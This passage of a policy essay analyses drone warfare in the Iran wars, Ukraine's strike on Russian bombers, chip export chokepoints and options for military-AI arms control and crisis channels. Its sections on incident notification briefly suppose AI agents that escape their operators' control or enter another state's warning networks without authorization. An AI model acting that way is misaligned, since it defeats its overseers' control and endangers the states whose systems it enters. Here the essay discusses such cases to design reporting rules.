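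Distance made Iran's own drones much less useful. Missile Matters' *The nature of the long range drone* explains that they took up to ten hours to reach Israel along predictable routes, so Israeli and allied aircraft shot most of them down. Iran therefore relied on ballistic missiles. According to JINSA's *Cost Estimates During the U.S. Israel Iran War* (2025), it fired 574 at a total cost of $1.1–6.6 billion and hit populated areas about 57 times, or roughly $19–116 million per hit.

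The United States helped defend Israel and used 14% of its THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at high altitude. Iran used between a third and half of its medium-range missiles. Because both sides' stocks shrank, the war may have weakened Iran's deterrent as much as it strengthened it. Eight months later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

### Iran in 2026

The second war began on February 28, 2026. The Times of Israel's *Hormuz tankers hit in apparent Iranian attacks as Qataris visit Tehran* describes the war's aims as destabilizing the regime and destroying Iran's missile and nuclear programs. This time Iran also attacked the Gulf states, where many targets lie only 100–300 km from Iranian launch sites. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* calls drones central to the first week of Iran's retaliation.

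The Shahed price comes from Arab News' *What cost-effective options do Gulf states have to counter the drone menace?*, the Patriot interceptor price from Small Wars Journal (2026), and the other American prices from CSIS's *Last Rounds?*.

| Weapon | Price of one | Multiple of a $35,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $1,000–2,500 | less than 0.1 |
| Shahed attack drone | $20,000–50,000 | 1 |
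| Sidewinder air-to-air missile | $447,000 | 13 |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | $1.03 million | 29 |
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE interceptor | $3.9 million | 111 |

CSIS finds that American forces rarely fired Patriots at cheap drones during the war, although many accounts compare the Patriot with the Shahed. The Americans had too few cheap interceptors, so they mostly used air-to-air missiles and aircraft with guns. The Gulf states may have fired Patriots at cheap drones early on. Patriots are needed more against ballistic missiles, where CSIS sees no good substitute for them.

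Iran and its allies launched about 4,400 attack drones before the ceasefire of April 7, and defenders stopped roughly 90% of them. If each interception had taken one AMRAAM, the missiles would have cost about $4 billion, compared with at most $220 million for all the drones. Ukrainian interceptors would have cost about $10 million. The cost imbalance therefore depends on which interceptors the defender owns, and a rich state can correct it within a few years.

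Each drone that got through cost Iran $200,000–500,000, including the cost of those that failed. Iran's missile hits in 2025 had cost at least 35 times as much, though a missile does far more damage. AI explains little of this, because a basic Shahed flies to coordinates entered before launch. The campaign is therefore evidence about cheap mass production more than about military AI.

Iran's retaliation did not stop the American attack while it was under way. The United States hit more than 13,000 targets in 39 days. It used between 1,060 and 1,430 of its 2,330 Patriot interceptors, according to Small Wars Journal, and replacing them will take about three and a half years. CSIS still judged that the United States had enough munitions to continue this war in any plausible scenario. Iran's launches fell much faster than American stocks. Within a week, Iran was firing 83% fewer drones and 90%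 fewer ballistic missiles than at the start. When fighting resumed in the summer, Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* found that Iranian attacks had damaged bases and killed people without reducing American operations.

### What held Washington back

Iran has done better against shipping. *Iran targets ships, downs US drones as Strait of Hormuz fighting escalates* (Swan, Schmitt and Bergman, New York Times, December 3, 2026) reports that Iran hit at least 15 commercial ships under American protection in the second half of November. Iranian officials privately admit that they can't destroy American warships. They attack tankers instead, to push up energy prices and put pressure on Washington.

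Iran's strategy is punishment more than denial. Iran can't make an American attack fail, so it threatens to harm others in response. The threat works because about a fifth of the world's oil used to pass through a strait beside Iran's coast. A state with the same drones but no such strait would have much less leverage.

The size of the disruption is uncertain. International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* reports that tracked traffic was 6% of normal at the end of November. But ships can switch off their transponders, and AVDD quotes an estimate that regional oil flows were still about 13 million barrels a day in early November. Flows had nearly recovered in October, at 15–16 million.

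President Trump held back from another major attack in November, at least for a time. The New Arab's *Is the Iran war really 'effectively over', as Trump says?* quotes him as saying that further military action "won't be necessary". He had just lost the midterm elections, and he and his officials admitted the war was partly to blame. Voters and energy prices seem to have influenced him more than the shortage of interceptors. Even this restraint is shaky, since American aircraft were still striking Iranian missile sites every other day, and by December the White House was again discussing major combat.

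Uncrewed aircraft also made it easier for Washington to continue. The United States has lost 69 large drones since February, including about a quarter of its Reapers. At more than $20 million each, they cost at least $1.4 billion. The Pentagon has said little about these losses, which would have been much harder to keep quiet if 69 crews had been aboard. The United States has also copied the Shahed, which Iran developed to offset American strength. The American version, LUCAS, costs $35,000 and now adds to that strength.

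The war may have restrained the United States most in Asia. CSIS warns that depleted American weapons stocks will for years limit US operations in any war with China, and that Japan may have to wait longer for 400 Tomahawk missiles. The Pentagon has also moved drones to the Gulf from its other regional commands, including the one for Asia. If Iran makes the United States use more weapons in a Gulf war, it also makes an American promise to defend Taiwan or Japan less convincing. A loss of American strength in Asia may give Beijing a reason to take risks, so weakening one great power does not necessarily make the world safer.

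### Ukraine's strike on nuclear bombers

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, destroyed aircraft from Russia's nuclear forces. Its security service, the SBU, had spent 18 months preparing. Agents smuggled drones and explosives into Russia, hid 117 drones in wooden containers on trucks, and opened the container roofs by remote control when the trucks were near the air bases. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) lists five target bases. The attack on one of them failed because the explosives went off on the way.

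The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Outside analysts confirm far fewer:

- Janes counts 12 aircraft destroyed, 11 of them bombers, plus two damaged and eight possibly damaged.
- OSW's *Ukraine deals blow to Russian strategic aviation* (2025) confirms 12 bombers destroyed or damaged.
- Meduza's *The impact of 'Spiderweb'* (2025) found visual evidence for the loss of 10–13 aircraft.
- The Insider puts 12–14 bombers out of service, at least for a time.

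Estimates of the share lost differ even more, from 9% to 20%, partly because analysts divide by different totals. CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers* gives Russia 126 bombers, so losing 11 would be a 9% loss. The Financial Times' 20% estimate includes damaged as well as destroyed aircraft, and counts only those that were ready for operations.

AI probably played a small part. The drones ran ArduPilot, a widely available autopilot that can follow a planned route, and remote pilots steered them over Russian mobile phone networks. The SBU says some drones lost their signal and completed the mission "using artificial intelligence". No independent source has confirmed how many did so, or whether the software recognized aircraft or only followed stored coordinates. People flew the drones individually, so they were not a swarm in the technical sense.

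Ukraine's drone strike on Russia's strategic bombers barely affected Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak, 2025) puts bombers at only 12–13% of Russia's nuclear delivery vehicles. Russia had 60 to 73 bombers of the two types included in that share and lost at least seven, or about 10–12% of those bombers but little more than 1% of all delivery vehicles. The strike did not hit submarines or land-based missiles, which matter most for a second strike.

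This helps explain why Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although it had added large drone attacks to its doctrine's possible triggers the year before. Meduza points out that the strike neither disrupted Russia's ability to retaliate nor threatened the state's existence. Starchak adds that Russia had used these bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine for years, which made them ordinary military targets in practice.

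Russia responded with a large conventional attack on Ukrainian cities a few days later. It also moved dozens of bombers to more remote bases, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia reportedly redeploys bombers to Far East bases after Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb*. Euromaidan Press' *ISW* describes satellite images of new aircraft shelters at one base in Russia's Kursk region and another in occupied Crimea, neither of them a main bomber base. Starchak blames the earlier lack of shelters mostly on inertia, since New START allowed hangars as long as inspectors could still count the aircraft.

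The strike therefore weakened Russia's air force without deterring Russia from anything. Its effect on nuclear stability depended heavily on fortunate circumstances. Ukraine claimed responsibility at once, and Russia was not in a nuclear crisis with the United States. If unidentified drones had burned the same bombers during such a crisis, Russian commanders would have had to consider whether an American first strike had begun.

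A larger attack could also do more harm. Starchak warns that similar operations could reach missile submarines in port and land-based missiles whose positions are known. He also says Russia could compensate by strengthening other nuclear forces while nobody is inspecting them. That would pressure the United States to respond. American bombers often stand in the open too, and the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* quotes the US Air Force chief, General David Allvin, wondering how the United States would cope with such an attack.

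### A veto over chips

A state can also restrain others by refusing to sell them something they need. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks of trade, finance and data tend to concentrate around a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub, and the institutions to use it, can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main examples were the internet and SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging system that banks use for international payments.

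ASML is a hub in the chip supply chain because it is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to make advanced chips. It can't export one without a Dutch license. Samsung and SK Hynix make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. South Korea has leverage because it controls both companies' exports.

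A blockade is easier when several states control different essential parts, because Washington has to persuade only one of them. Cai and Zhang claim that Washington needs both the Dutch and the South Koreans. That would be right if the two countries sold interchangeable products, because China could buy from whichever refused to join. But the Dutch sell lithography machines, which chip factories need, and the South Koreans sell memory, which AI processors also need. Suppose four countries each have an independent 80% chance of agreeing to sell to China. China has a 99.8% chance of getting what it needs if any one of them is enough, but only a 41% chance if it needs all four.

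The Netherlands can block an ASML sale that Washington would allow, but it can't easily complete one that Washington opposes. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, and American export rules cover some foreign products that contain or depend on American technology.

### What the Dutch and the South Koreans did

The older machines that the Netherlands kept licensing use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Each of the main decisions since 2023 either moved toward the American position or restored, under tighter terms, something Washington had taken away.

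| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | The Netherlands requires licenses for ASML's more advanced DUV machines |
| October 2023 | Washington extends its own rules to two slightly older models |
| January 2024 | ASML announces that the Dutch government has partly revoked a license for China |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands takes over the licensing of the two older models |
| December 2024 | Washington restricts HBM sales to China, including sales by South Korean firms |
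| August 2025 | Washington cancels Samsung's and SK Hynix's standing permission to bring American tools into their Chinese factories |
| December 2025 | Washington gives both firms permits for 2026 only |

The Dutch did slow Washington down, though they eventually adopted most of the restrictions it wanted. The delay mattered because Chinese companies used the time to stock up on machines, and they accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could use DUV machines to produce more advanced chips than American officials had hoped.

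South Korea got less, although Cai and Zhang credit it with "highly sophisticated" bargaining because it won exemptions for its companies' Chinese factories. Washington later withdrew those exemptions. South Korea's position in memory is also weaker than you would expect from a share of over 90%. By mid-2025 the research firm Counterpoint put the American company Micron at about 21% of the HBM market, so Washington has a supplier at home.

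China has restrained Washington more effectively. In October 2025 it threatened much tighter controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons. After Trump met Xi Jinping that month, the United States suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. This is the best example of a chokepoint restraining a great power, but China is a great power itself, not a mid-sized holder.

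### The Nexperia dispute

That rule also played a part in the clearest test of Dutch power against Beijing. Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips, many of which cost only a few cents, for cars and electronics. Its owner is the Chinese company Wingtech, which Washington had blacklisted in December 2024. The dispute unfolded quickly:

1. In June 2025 American officials told the Dutch government that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape American restrictions, according to court documents.
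2. On September 30, a day after Washington announced the new rule on subsidiaries, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of Nexperia's major decisions. It said it feared that the owner would move technology and production out of Europe, and denied acting on American orders. An Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive a week later.
3. On October 4 China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package about 70% of its chips. Carmakers warned of shortages, and Honda cut production in North America.
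4. After the meeting between Trump and Xi on October 30, China began to allow exports again.
5. On November 19 the Dutch government suspended its order, though the court's suspension of the chief executive remained.

The Netherlands had legal control of Nexperia's headquarters, but the factory that finished its chips was in China. Nexperia's European side stopped sending silicon wafers to that factory, so each half of the company could disrupt the other. The Dutch won some influence over how the company was run but gave up their strongest measure within two months. The United States and China made the agreement that eased the shortage.

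ASML's monopoly didn't protect the Netherlands from Chinese pressure. Carrying out a threat to cut off ASML's remaining sales to China would have cost the company a great deal of money and might have led Beijing to retaliate elsewhere. Control of a chokepoint is useful mainly against a state that can't hit back at something equally important.

### Replacement, pressure and seizure

Customers who depend on a chokepoint have a strong incentive to find a way around it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers, some of them formerly at ASML, had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. It could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The government aimed to reach that stage by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The prototype may never match ASML's machines, but each new restriction makes China more willing to pay for an inferior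 substitute.

A great power can also pressure the supplier. In January 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that memory makers could either pay a 100% tariff or build in America. South Korea would find it hard to respond by withholding memory. Gupta notes that the country's $75 billion effort to build its own AI runs on Nvidia chips, which Nvidia can't make without the memory. South Korea also relies on American troops for its defense.

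Some mid-sized states have joined the American supply network instead of bargaining from outside it. In February 2026 India signed the Pax Silica declaration, an American-led agreement to coordinate supply chains from minerals to AI models. Gupta calls this "managed dependency". India probably gains better access to chips, but it will find it harder to use its position against Washington.

The most dangerous way around a chokepoint is to seize it. Taiwan is the main worry because its factories make most of the world's advanced processors. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could remotely disable the EUV machines there if China invaded. Disabling them would remove much of the gain from capturing the factories intact. But that prospect would not deter an attacker that mainly wanted to deprive the United States of chips, since disabling the machines would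 also cut off the supply.

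## Rules and crisis channels among many holders

Drones and export licenses have only occasionally restrained the great powers. States can also try to restrain one another by agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, but the kind of treaty those two signed is poorly suited to military AI.

### Why Cold War treaties transfer poorly

A Cold War arms treaty bound two governments, limited weapons that both could count, and sent inspectors to sites that both could name. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example of how well physical inspection could work. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, and the two looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off.

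No instrument can verify limits on military software. A drone that picks its own targets and one that waits for a person may be the same machine with a different setting, which an army can change after inspectors leave. Fujimoto and Benz mention research that tries to work out what a neural network has learned, but they say its results would not yet convince all experts. A numerical limit, such as a cap of 1,000 missiles, would also do little to restrict a targeting program, because a state can make more copies with almost no effort.

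A treaty between two states also does not restrain a third. New START, which covered only Russia and the United States, has expired, and China refuses three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. When Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

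Limits among several powers are possible when the weapons are easy to count. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. The limits held for more than a decade. But Japan resented its lower rank, gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and was out of the treaty by the end of 1936. States negotiating limits on military AI would have the same quarrel over rank, and they would have nothing as easy to count as battleships.

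### Four instruments

Governments have four main ways to manage the danger by agreement, and only the first needs a count.

| Instrument | Example for military AI | What other states can check |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on capability | A cap on each state's AI chips | Large stocks of chips |
| Rules of use | No uncrewed aircraft near another state's missile bases | What the aircraft do |
| Notification of incidents | A warning that an AI agent has escaped its operator's control | Whether the warning fits their own records |
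| Direct crisis lines | A link between two command centers | Whether anybody answers |

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control in the strict sense and suggest confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of ceilings. The last three instruments are mostly confidence-building measures.

Rules of use work best when the other side can see whether a state obeys them. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed not to stage mock attacks on each other's ships. Neither navy had to reveal anything about its equipment, because a captain could see what the other ship was doing. A similar rule for drones could include any number of states, because it would not set a ratio of forces that a new member could upset. It could not cover whether a person or a program decided to fire, which is what people worry about most, because other states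 could not see how that decision was made.

Notification is meant to keep a victim from mistaking a stray agent for a deliberate attack. A warning is persuasive only if governments seldom use one to disguise an attack. Suppose an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an operation, and that governments report 80% of accidents before the victim finds them but report only 10% of operations as accidents. A reported intrusion is then 89% likely to be an accident. If governments learn to report 60% of their operations as accidents, the figure falls to 57%. At the original 10% rate, an unreported intrusion is 82% likely to be deliberate, so an innocent government that fails to notice its own stray agent looks worse than it would have without the notification system.

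A crisis line can't prove that what either side says is true, but it lets leaders ask a question before they act on a guess. It works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Ten lines or one

Five states need ten bilateral lines to connect every pair, and the nine nuclear powers need 36. A shared channel needs only one connection per state, so a tenth nuclear power would add one connection instead of nine bilateral lines.

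The shared channel also helps when an alarm spreads from one rivalry to the next, because one message about an American alert could reach Russia, China and India before each drew its own conclusions. The sender also couldn't give India and Pakistan different accounts.

A shared crisis channel becomes less secret as members join. If each member's terminal has a 5% chance of having been penetrated by spies, the chance that an outsider can read the traffic is 10% with two members, 23% with five and 37% with nine. Disclosure to the members themselves is a bigger problem. A government that admits its agent got into a Chinese warning network would be telling every other member that the network is vulnerable.

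Encryption can let two states talk privately over shared equipment. This saves money, but the other states no longer hear the message, and letting them hear it is a main purpose of a shared channel. States could sensibly send routine notices and general denials on the common channel and exchange technical details in pairs. They would still have to trust whoever built the equipment, and a false message sent to nine capitals can do more harm than one sent to a single capital.

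The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, runs a project called CATALINK to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict. Three of its staff, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, say in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis. This is probably true for any number of states, because officers who have never used a line are unlikely to believe what comes over it in an emergency.

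### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a broader pledge in 2022, which covered actions critical to informing that decision as well as carrying it out. The broader wording matters because states are much more likely to use AI to analyze warning data or draft options than to launch weapons. Neither statement covers Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

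When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. China's foreign ministry said the two militaries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

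On November 10, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

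Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree about what should trigger a notice through such a channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects notice when an autonomous agent gains unauthorized access to systems in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would keep the number of notices manageable, but it would miss the most dangerous case for strategic stability, an agent that enters a warning network and damages nothing. A better rule might require notice of serious harm to ordinary systems and of any unauthorized access to military command and warning systems.

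Triolo also points out that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Governments can't use a crisis channel to share incidents they don't know about, and OpenAI took almost three months to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion.

After the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese version is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". In late November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted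 that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

Even Bessent's version would allow AI to act with little human control. He also said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, which is a far stricter standard than "major" actions. Under the "major" standard, a general could order an attack and leave every choice of target to software. An officer who approved each recommendation within two seconds would satisfy both standards. The 2024 pledge is narrower than Bessent's version but more useful, because it concerns a single decision that everybody can identify.

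These agreements still matter to other states, because a war between the United States and China would hurt them too. But five states would need ten incident channels, one for each pair, and this is only one of them. It doesn't cover an agent that a Turkish or Emirati operator has lost control of, and India would learn of an incident only if Washington or Beijing chose to tell it. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks even this may be close to the most that US-Chinese relations allow. China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept second place.

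### Rules without the leading two

The Netherlands and South Korea, two mid-sized holders, started the best-known effort to write wider rules, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

| Summit | States that endorsed the main document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | about 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | about 60 | Yes | No |
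| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 present | No | No |

None of these documents is legally binding. The organizers did not invite Russia to the first summit. Among mid-sized holders, Israel attended in 2023 without signing, and India did not endorse the Seoul document. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine all signed in 2026. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defense minister, described the governments' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, since each wants limits on the technology but fears being the only one to follow them.

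Support is broader in the UN General Assembly, where a vote commits a state to less. In December 2024, 159 states supported a Dutch and South Korean resolution on AI in the military domain, and only Russia and North Korea voted against it. In late 2025, well over 100 states supported a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia were among the handful that opposed it. The United States already promises human control over nuclear use, so it probably objected less to the principle than to letting states without nuclear weapons supervise it.

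According to Royal Australian Air Force teaching material, middle powers now face a strategic choice because the United States and China have become less engaged. The argument for making rules without them is that other countries supply much of the military AI in use. If Israel, South Korea and Turkey (the leading exporter of armed drones) required in their export contracts that a person approve each strike, the rule would apply to more armies than a promise between Trump and Xi would. Rules can also influence states that never sign. Canada led the campaign for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, and the United States, which did not join, has barely used such mines since 1991.

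The mine ban is also good evidence for the other side. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it because Russia, which had never joined, had invaded Ukraine. They had kept to the ban while doing so carried little risk. A rule without the great powers would be almost useless for nuclear stability. Seven pairs of nuclear states have strong reason to plan for war with each other, and all of them except India and Pakistan include the United States, China or Russia.

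The middle powers' rules are most likely to succeed with exported drones, regional rivalries and the conduct of uncrewed ships and aircraft. They have little influence on nuclear command, where the states that would need to change their behavior are staying away. If Washington and Beijing return, starting from a text that 35 governments have already debated will be better than starting without one.

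### Stability or a cartel

Some suppliers would rather stop military AI from spreading than write rules for everyone who gets it. Fewer holders would mean fewer suspects after an attack and fewer weak nuclear states able to automate their threats.

Buyers see the same policy as a way for strong states to stay strong, and they can point to history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Several examine the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. One of these concludes that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in America's lead. That study contrasts the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop further spread.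 By that reasoning, a similar deal on AI has to wait until the United States and China agree on what a stable balance looks like.

The NPT recognized five nuclear-armed states and asked all others not to acquire nuclear weapons. India called the treaty discriminatory, never signed it, and in 1974 tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Suppliers can argue from this case that sharing civilian technology armed a new state, and recipients can argue that an unequal treaty did not stop a determined state.

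The newest US export rule shows how a dispute between the two leading countries can harm third countries. It took effect on November 19, 2026, and requires licenses for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It is meant to keep Chinese firms from renting those chips abroad, but it exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule therefore puts a Brazilian firm that wants to build a data center in Brazil at a disadvantage to an American competitor building there.

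Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes, offers recipients benefits in return for their consent. Under the proposal, modeled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and jointly restrict supplies to states that stay outside. This is fairer than simply denying recipients supplies. But a recipient would have to believe that the benefits will continue after it has given up the chance to build its own AI, and the experience of states that rented American servers or licensed American parts gives it reason to ask for guarantees.

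Whether limits on the spread of military AI make war less likely depends a good deal on which states they restrict. In Powell's bargaining model, war becomes possible when military power no longer matches what each side holds. Limits that apply equally to two rivals slow the growth of such a mismatch, but limits can cause one if friendly states keep selling to one of the rivals. An embargo on Armenia alone before 2020 would have made attacking more attractive to Azerbaijan. The technology matters as well, because a state that can't buy better sensors for its early-warning system may be more likely to act on a false alarm. There is a decent case for withholding the strongest hacking models from everyone who lacks them, and a much weaker one for withholding military AI in general.

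Suppliers would also need China's cooperation, since nearly all of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Bessent complains about "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. But China gains customers and influence each time one of its companies releases a model, so it would want a large concession in return for stopping these releases.

### What inspectors could count

Chips are the only part of AI that resembles a missile, because they are physical objects made in a few factories, and training a frontier model takes a great many of them. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body keep a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centers. The body would also oversee production of the small security processor they want on each AI chip. Representatives of each major bloc would be on site, and shipments would be in sealed packaging. Inspectors would closely examine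 a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, for tampering.

The table shows what such a system can and can't catch with that sample, assuming that inspectors always recognize a tampered device when they test one.

| Tampered devices | Chance that inspectors test at least one | What a cheat could do with them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | Possibly copy a powerful model out of the system |
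| 10 | 1% | Run or retrain a model in breach of the rules |
| 1,000 | 63% | Do the same on a larger scale |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | Train a frontier model |

Verification of this kind would therefore apply mainly to the states that train the largest models. This is roughly the reverse of the NPT, whose inspectors spend most of their time in countries without nuclear weapons. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so most of the inspections would take place there. Mid-sized states might find this a fair bargain because it would let them check whether either leading state was seeking dominance, but the United States would probably find it hard to accept for the same reason.

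The system would do little about the military AI that has already spread. Aarne and Petrie accept that some actors would still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, and they think consumer graphics chips could likely be exempt. Drone targeting software needs no more computing power than that. Even if every government signed a chip treaty, a defense ministry that had already downloaded an open-weight model could keep running it on a few old machines.
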